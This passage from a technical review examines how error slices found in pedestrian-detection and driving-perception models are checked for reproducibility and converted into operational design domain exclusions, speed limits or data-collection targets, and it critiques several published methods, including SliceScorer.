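A slice is more likely to be found again elsewhere if the condition in its name causes the errors. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, tested for this kind of cause in a segmentation model. They used 7,394 images from CARLA, a driving simulator that draws its pedestrians from a fixed set of 3D figures and records the exact properties of each one. For 24,424 pedestrians, they measured the IoU between the model's outline and the true outline. Two figures, numbers 9 and 23, had the lowest average IoU, and they asked whether the model had trouble with the figures themselves.

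For each comparison with one of the four best figures, they matched every pedestrian in the smaller group with the most similar one in the other group. Similarity depended on five properties: distance from the car, share of the body that is visible, number of pixels, size of the bounding box, and horizontal position in the image. They scaled each property from 0 to 1, computed the straight-line distance between the two pedestrians, and dropped pairs more than 0.2 apart. The average difference in IoU within the remaining pairs shows how much of the gap remains when these properties are similar.

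| Compared with figure | Gap to figure 9 | After matching | Gap to figure 23 | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

The weakness on figure 9 almost disappeared, while the one on figure 23 grew. Figure 9 evidently tended to appear in difficult positions. Pedestrians with figures 4, 24 and 26 who were matched to figure 9 averaged an IoU of only 0.38 to 0.43, compared with 0.60 to 0.62 for other pedestrians with those figures. More training images of figure 9 would probably be a waste of money, but more of figure 23 might help, since the training data contained only half as many examples of it as of the best figure.

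The matching can only account for properties in the table. Matching on one property reduced the spread of the differences within pairs by up to 13%, and each additional property helped less, which leaves much of the variation between similar pedestrians unexplained. Gannamaneni and colleagues also left out every pedestrian with an IoU of 0, so their result covers poor outlines but not complete misses. They seem to have scored the model on its training images, where errors may follow a different pattern than on new images.

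The choice of properties to match on also affects the answer. If figure 9 were a child, its small size would be partly why it is hard to see, so matching on pixels and box size would remove a real effect. An engineer who wants to know whether the detector has trouble with children should match on distance and visibility but not on size.

Engineers could apply the same test to real recordings, such as SWD's "dark clothing" slices on BDD100K, by pairing each pedestrian in dark clothes with one in bright clothes of similar size and occlusion at the same time of day. If the gap between the two groups closed, something other than clothing would have caused it. But an average over all pairs can still hide a combination of factors. In the running example, the detector handles fully visible pedestrians as well at night as by day, so the whole gap between night and day comes from half-hidden pedestrians.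 Engineers would see this only by averaging the pairs separately for each degree of occlusion.

### A protocol for repeating the search

The steps below use ordinary statistical tools and would work with any of the search methods.

1. Divide the recordings into two parts by scene, so that no scene contributes to both. If several scenes show the same street on the same day, keep them together.
2. Run the search on the first part only. Write down each condition in words, together with the settings of the search, before anyone looks at the second part.
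3. In the second part, collect every object that fits the description, whether or not the detector found it, and measure the error rate. Calculate its uncertainty by resampling whole scenes instead of single objects.
4. Return to the first part, draw as many scenes from it as it contains, at random and with replacement, and rerun the search. Do this 100 times with different random seeds and count how often each condition comes back.
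5. Retrain the detector with, say, five different seeds and repeat the search on each version. A condition that returns for all five probably has to do with the training data or the scenes themselves. One that returns for a single version still matters if that version is in the car, but an update may remove it.
6. For the conditions that remain, compare matched objects as in the study of simulated pedestrians, then measure the error rate in a city or season that neither part contained.

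The second part can be used only once. If engineers see a condition's result there, change the condition and measure it again, they are searching the second part too, and its error rates become inflated like those of the first.

The main drawback is the number of recordings needed. For a miss rate of 15% to be two standard errors above an average of 10%, the second part needs an effective sample size of about 200 for that condition. With 40 labelled objects per scene and a ρ of 0.5, that takes about 4,200 objects from 105 scenes. The nuScenes validation set has only 24 daytime scenes with rain, too few to confirm a weakness of that size even if all of them were used.

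## Turning a discovered slice into an exclusion from the operating domain

A weakness that recurs in new recordings and after retraining is probably real, but it doesn't yet limit where a vehicle may drive. An exclusion has to describe a situation that the vehicle can recognise in time to avoid, but most slices found in driving data describe a pedestrian.

### Five requirements

A slice can become an exclusion if it meets these requirements:

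1. Someone can state it as a rule, with limits that leave no doubt whether a situation falls under it.
2. The vehicle, or the people who plan its routes, can check the rule before the detector has to work, for example with a clock, a map, a weather report or a rain sensor.
3. The rule covers the whole condition, and engineers have measured the error on everything it covers, since a discovered slice often holds only the failures.
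4. On new recordings, the error outside the exclusion is low enough for the vehicle to drive there.
5. The operator can accept the loss of the driving that the rule forbids.

"Low enough" should mean meeting a fixed target, such as a maximum miss rate for pedestrians within stopping distance. SWD's usual cut-off moves with the average miss rate. When the overall miss rate is 5.7%, a slice counts as weak if its miss rate is 8.6% or higher. If an exclusion lowered the overall rate to 3.0%, the cut-off would fall to 4.5%, so engineers who excluded every slice above it would keep finding more to exclude.

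### Four slices against the requirements

| Slice | Stated as a rule | Checked before the detector is needed | Covers the whole condition | Error outside it | Lost driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Yes | Yes | Yes, with much driving that has no problem | Not measured | Depends on the service |
| Occluded pedestrian in dark clothing | Yes | No | Yes, if the labels are right | Not measured | Unknown without a rule about places |
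| Far, sparsely scanned pedestrian | Yes | No | Yes | Not measured | Nearly all driving |
| Unnamed embedding cluster | No | Only on the road | Unknown | Not measured | Unknown |

Night comes closest to a workable exclusion rule. The rule could start when the sun is six degrees below the horizon, which a vehicle can calculate from the time and its position. Tunnels would need a separate rule. But a night rule would exclude far more than the slice. MCSD's pedestrian slice in BDD100K holds at most about 250 of the roughly 8,000 night images in the test set, so the rule would exclude more than 30 night images for every image in the slice. A robotaxi service that earns much of its money in the evening would find that hard to accept without better evidence.

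To apply the rule "occluded pedestrian in dark clothing", a vehicle would have to detect the pedestrian before it could check the clothing. Planners could instead avoid streets with many parked cars, where pedestrians are often partly hidden. Engineers would need new measurements of the error on those streets, because this is a different rule.

The slice of distant pedestrians with few laser points has the same problem, because Cao and colleagues count the points inside a hand-drawn box. Distant pedestrians can also appear on almost any road, so the vehicle can't avoid them by choosing a different route. But it can reduce how far ahead it needs to see by driving more slowly.

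An exclusion based on an unnamed cluster has no rule in words, but the vehicle could still apply it by embedding each camera image while driving and measuring how close the image lies to the cluster. The vehicle would detect the condition only once it was already in it, so a match could trigger a slower speed or a safe stop but couldn't help anyone plan a route. Recognising that the vehicle has entered the condition is also difficult. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, and list detecting that a vehicle has left its ODD among the challenges the practitioners face.

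### The gain from a perfect exclusion

The worst slice that SWD found for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, occluded pedestrians whom CLIP labelled "not blurry", gives an idea of what an exclusion could achieve. Gannamaneni and colleagues put it at 14.2% of the pedestrians, with a corrected miss rate of 22.1%, against 5.7% overall. If a slice has a share s of the pedestrians and a miss rate e_S, and the overall miss rate is e, the miss rate among the others is:

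e_rest = (e − s · e_S) / (1 − s) = (0.0570 − 0.1422 × 0.2206) / 0.8578 = 0.030

Of every 10,000 pedestrians, 1,422 are in the slice, and they account for 314 of the detector's 570 misses. Excluding the slice would remove a seventh of the pedestrians and more than half of the misses, leaving 256 misses among 8,578 pedestrians, a miss rate of 3.0%.

This is probably an optimistic estimate. The 22.1% includes SWD's correction for mislabelled crops, which is least reliable for blur. If the true miss rate in the slice were 15%, the rate outside the slice would be 4.2%. Both figures also leave out small pedestrians, whom detectors usually miss more often.

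### Why a rule about roads, light or weather captures less

An operating domain can exclude occluded pedestrians only indirectly, by excluding places, times and weather in which they are more common. This also excludes pedestrians the model would have detected. In the invented examples below, each rule excludes 4,000 of the 10,000 pedestrians. The road rule excludes streets with dense parking, which contain 60% of the occluded pedestrians. The weather rule is unrelated to occlusion, so it excludes 40% of them, the same share as of other pedestrians.

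| Excluded | Pedestrians excluded | Share of the slice excluded | Misses left | Miss rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 570 | 5.7% |
| The slice itself | 1,422 | 100% | 256 | 3.0% |
| Streets with dense parking | 4,000 | 60% | 288 | 4.8% |
| A kind of weather | 4,000 | 40% | 342 | 5.7% |

The road rule achieves a third of the possible reduction and excludes almost three times as many pedestrians as the slice contains. The weather rule achieves none of the reduction, because although the vehicle would miss fewer people in total, this is only because it would drive less, and the gain would disappear if it drove the same distance in other weather.

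An exclusion rule lowers the miss rate only if it covers a larger share of the slice than of the other pedestrians. If the slice is occluded pedestrians and parked cars hide people as often by day as by night, a ban on night driving would not lower the miss rate. The ban would work well in the running example, where the detector fails on half-hidden pedestrians only in the dark. Excluding night leaves 313 misses among 8,000 pedestrians, or 3.9%, the same rate as excluding only the 800 pedestrians in the slice.

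Engineers could measure these shares by counting the pedestrians that each BDD100K image tag covers, both inside and outside SWD's slice. Even the best rule based on these tags may be poor, because they don't record parked cars.

### Why average precision can't be subtracted

This calculation works for miss rates because a miss rate is an average over pedestrians. It doesn't work for AP, the score that Yu and colleagues report for their BDD100K slices.

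Suppose a detector finds the only pedestrian in the daytime data with a confidence of 0.9 and reports one false positive at 0.6. In the night data, it finds the only pedestrian at 0.5 and reports one false positive at 0.2. The pedestrian ranks above the false positive in each half, so AP is 100% both by day and at night. When the halves are combined, the daytime false positive ranks above the night pedestrian. Precision is then 1 at the first pedestrian and 2/3 at the second, so AP falls to 83%.

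Excluding night would thus raise AP from 83% to 100%, although the detector's AP at night was also 100%. The reverse can also happen, so the 53.8% on MCSD's pedestrian slice and the 71.4% on all test images don't determine the AP on the remaining images. Someone would have to rerun the evaluation without the excluded recordings. Counting misses and false alarms on the remaining images at the vehicle's confidence threshold would be more useful.

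### Collecting data, slowing down or adding a sensor

Engineers usually have cheaper options than an exclusion, and collecting more data seems the obvious first choice. One practitioner interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues said that if the model is too weak in part of the operating domain, such as night or snow, the team selects more samples from it. Gannamaneni and colleagues also recommend targeted data collection for the slices that SWD finds. In the experiment with HiBug2, 500 images from the worst slices improved a detector far more than 500 random ones.

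The interviews also show the limits of this approach. The same practitioner said that some kinds of data, such as images with animals, are hard to find even in large collections. Another suspected that annotators label people less accurately on a rainy night than by day. If so, new images from the weak condition would bring new labeling errors, and some of the slice's existing labels might already be wrong.

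More data also can't replace information that the sensor never recorded. A pedestrian who returns three laser points may simply look like a post.

The slice of distant, sparsely scanned pedestrians could become a speed limit instead of a ban, since speed is already part of an ODD description. A vehicle that needs one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² stops from 50 km/h in 30 metres and from 69 km/h in 50 metres. If its detector is reliable only up to 30 metres, it could drive at up to 50 km/h. On a wet road, where it might brake at only 4 m/s², the limit would be 43 km/h.

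The method depends on the detector being reliable at the shorter distance. Cao and colleagues found that both of their detectors missed the same 19.7% of all objects between 10 and 30 metres away. Part of this figure comes from their strict matching rule, and a vehicle gets many more chances to detect an object as it approaches. An engineer would still need the miss rate over a whole approach, which single frames don't provide.

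Adding a sensor helps if it detects what the first one misses. In the rule about far, sparsely scanned pedestrians, the camera and LiDAR detectors missed the same 82%, so combining their finished detections could recover at most the other 18%. A model that combines the raw signals might do better, since weak signals from both sensors can together be enough for a detection. Otherwise, the vehicle needs a third kind of sensor.

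Practitioners seem to expect the ODD to grow. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 people, most from carmakers and their suppliers. One described starting with an initial ODD, learning what the system can do, and then widening the ODD. A majority also wanted a description of a zone beyond the ODD in which the system performs worse but is still safe. A weak slice could mark such a zone, where the vehicle drives more slowly or keeps a greater distance.

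Starting with a narrow ODD also means that slice discovery helps engineers decide whether to widen the ODD, rather than what to exclude. If night is outside the ODD from the beginning, they need evidence that the detector has no serious weakness at night before they let the vehicle drive then. A search for slices can find weaknesses that give them reason to wait.

The published experiments with SWD, MCSD, VISLIX, HiBug2 and GH-ESD end with a list of slices or a retrained model. Neither they nor the two interview studies report a case where a discovered slice became an exclusion for a vehicle on public roads. The delayed launch in snowy regions that Johnson and colleagues describe is an invented example. Real cases may well exist unreported, because carmakers seldom publish how they arrived at a particular limit.

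### Drawing the domain from recorded data

Instead of removing conditions from a domain that experts have written down, one can build the whole domain from recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this with kernels, bell-shaped functions that are highest at a recorded condition and fall off with distance from it. Each recorded condition i contributes an affinity αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 to any condition x. The combined affinity is:

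α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition x belongs to the domain if its combined affinity α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose the only parameter is speed, the recordings contain 40 and 50 km/h, and each kernel has a width of 5 km/h. At 45 km/h, each kernel contributes exp(−½), or 0.61, so the combined affinity is 1 − 0.39², or 0.85. At 60 km/h, it is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.8, the domain would include 45 km/h but not 60 km/h.

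The method sets kernel widths from the data, giving a wide kernel to a recorded condition with close neighbours and a narrow one to an isolated condition, so a single unusual recording adds little to the domain. It then sets the threshold so that a chosen share of held-out recordings, 10% in the main test, falls outside the domain.

Engineers can also mark recorded conditions as forbidden. The method then shrinks the kernels that contribute most to the affinity at those points until the affinity there is below a set limit. An error slice could supply these points if it were defined by conditions such as light level and rainfall rather than by properties of pedestrians. Christensen and colleagues didn't try this.

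The real test case is collision avoidance between aircraft, for which the correct domain is known. The data consisted of 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. At the chosen threshold, more than 99% of the test states that the method accepted belonged to the true domain, but it accepted only 59% of the true domain's test states for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones. The recordings didn't cover large parts of the domain, and the method leaves out regions they don't cover.

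In a further experiment, part of the vertical domain was treated as forbidden. A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses all the permitted recordings, wrongly accepted 55% of new points from the forbidden part. The kernel method accepted 4.2% of new forbidden points before it received any forbidden examples and 0.55% afterwards.

For road vehicles, the main drawback, which Christensen and colleagues state themselves, is that the resulting domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. BDD100K has about 40,000 night images, so night would be well inside a domain built from it, however badly a detector performed there. Forbidden examples change this only near the points someone has marked.

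The method also suits driving conditions less well than flight states. The distance between two speeds or altitudes is obvious, but someone would have to define the distance between a construction zone and a roundabout. The data also become sparser as parameters are added. In a synthetic test with five dimensions, the default kernel widths and a fixed threshold of 0.5 produced a region whose IoU with the true one was at most 0.03, compared with up to 0.59 for a different width setting. The paper therefore recommends setting the threshold from held-out data.

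The boundary results from up to hundreds of thousands of overlapping kernels, so a person can't read it like the rule "no driving in fog". Christensen and colleagues call the representation interpretable, which is fair for a single condition, because anyone can look up its affinity and the recordings nearby. One can also plot two parameters at a time. But an operator can't state the boundary in a sentence, and a regulator who wanted to know whether wet roads at dusk are allowed would have to run the program for many combinations. The method provides a rule only in the sense that a computer can apply it, so it is better suited to monitoring a vehicle than to describing its limits.

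### Recognising excluded conditions from images

An exclusion that depends on weather or road features works only if the vehicle recognises them. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general vision-language models can do this without special training. They collected 2,320 images of 232 conditions and road features, from hail to signs that are hard to read. With a plain list of all the labels, GPT-4o recognised the labelled feature in 40% of the images. The best prompt, which divided the task among five expert roles and gave each one reasoning steps, raised this to 73%. When four models were compared using that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73% and GPT-4o 72%, and scores for weather alone ranged from 32% to 77%. Ünal and colleagues consider these scores too low for use on board, where a missed condition would let the system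 drive outside its operating domain, but sufficient for checking routes in advance if people review the results. Most of the images were taken in daylight, and the test can't measure false alarms because each image has only one label. On Mapillary Vistas, a street-scene dataset with broader categories, GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 18% of its detections were wrong.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

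All the slices so far come from conditions in the test data. An untested condition has no measured error, so nobody can show that it is safe to include. Aich and colleagues rank untested combinations of conditions with SliceScorer, a fixed formula based on how rare each combination is and how badly the model did on similar combinations that have been tested.

For the first factor, SliceScorer estimates how common the value of each of the eight properties is in the test data, multiplies the eight shares, and raises the product to the power 0.6 to get the exposure E. For the second, it finds up to five tested combinations with the most similar descriptions, according to a text-embedding model. It multiplies each one's similarity by its error rate and takes the highest result r, but at most 0.8. The score is:

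φ = (1 − E)² · (1 + r)

If the closest tested combination has an error rate of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.9, r is 0.54 and the second factor is 1.54. The first factor barely varies, because a product of eight shares is always small. For a common combination, with shares of 0.8 for clear weather, 0.8 for daylight, 0.7 for dry roads, 0.6 for city centres, 0.5 for three other values and 0.2 for the last, E is 0.05 and the first factor is 0.90. For a very rare combination, the first factor is almost 1. Rarity can therefore change the score by only about a tenth, while failures in similar conditions can change it by up to 80%.

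The experiments support this. At a budget of 500 recommendations, SliceScorer without the rarity factor did as well as the complete version on both models for which Aich and colleagues give figures. The similarity that matters so much is between words, and two conditions with similar names need not be equally hard for a model.

Inside the declared domain there are 3,840 combinations. One of the eight properties is the type of question that the model has to answer. Without its five values, 768 driving conditions remain. Aich and colleagues compared SliceScorer with SliceLine and with a simple additive model inspired by Slice Finder, both adapted to rank untested combinations. To know which recommendations were good, they ran the models on a separate collection of about 329,000 examples. The score, regret, is the average failure rate of the best possible list minus that of the recommended list,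 so lower is better:

| Tested model | Budget | SliceScorer | SliceLine | Slice Finder (adapted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiseAD | 500 | 0.562 | 0.515 | 0.510 |
| WiseAD | 1,000 | 0.385 | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| WiseAD | 5,000 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.076 |
| DriveMM | 500 | 0.349 | 0.288 | 0.319 |
| DriveMM | 1,000 | 0.211 | 0.154 | 0.181 |
| DriveMM | 5,000 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| Cosmos | 500 | 0.485 | 0.392 | 0.442 |
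| Cosmos | 1,000 | 0.311 | 0.252 | 0.245 |
| Cosmos | 5,000 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 |

SliceScorer had the highest regret of the three methods in all six cases with a budget of 500 or 1,000. Aich and colleagues note that it aims for variety as well as risk, and its lists were the most varied in five of those cases. They emphasise the results at a budget of 5,000, where SliceScorer's regret was 65% lower than the adapted Slice Finder's on DriveMM and 71% lower on Cosmos.

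A budget of 5,000 is larger than the 3,840 combinations in the domain, some of which had already been tested. A method that ranks all the untested combinations would therefore recommend every one, whatever their order. The adapted Slice Finder seems to have returned only 1,000 recommendations, because its variety score is identical to four decimal places at budgets of 1,000 and 5,000 on all three models. If so, the 65% and 71% mostly reflect a longer list. SliceLine, which apparently returned more recommendations than Slice Finder, scored nearly the same as SliceScorer.

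Aich and colleagues tested random choice only outside the declared domain, where an extended vocabulary with values such as tunnels, dusk and heavy rain allows more than 91 million combinations. At a budget of 5,000, SliceScorer's regret was 0.353 on WiseAD, 0.183 on DriveMM and 0.151 on Cosmos, compared with 0.356, 0.183 and 0.151 for random choice. These results give no reason to prefer SliceScorer to random choice outside the domain, but the test probably couldn't distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, because the separate collection can cover only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

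The accuracy of the scene-property labels is also uncertain, because a vision-language model assigned them and the experts who checked them had low agreement (kappa of 0.24). A mislabelled image counts towards the wrong combination, and some combinations may have too few images to offset the error.

SliceNav, the larger system around SliceScorer, lets engineers request tests in ordinary language. A language model interprets the request and chooses the steps, which can include adding values to the vocabulary, ranking untested combinations, finding or generating images, and running the perception model on them. When asked about tunnels and underpasses, SliceNav added "tunnel" to the list of environments and ranked combinations such as a foggy day in a tunnel with dense traffic, but no underpass appeared among the top recommendations.

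Finding suitable images was harder than ranking the combinations. For foggy highways, 225 of the 240 combinations were untested, and SliceNav's top recommendations were at intersections. The images it retrieved covered only two conditions, both on dry roads by day and away from intersections. Engineers relying on this test would still have no error rate for the recommended conditions and would have to exclude them from the operating domain until someone recorded images of them.
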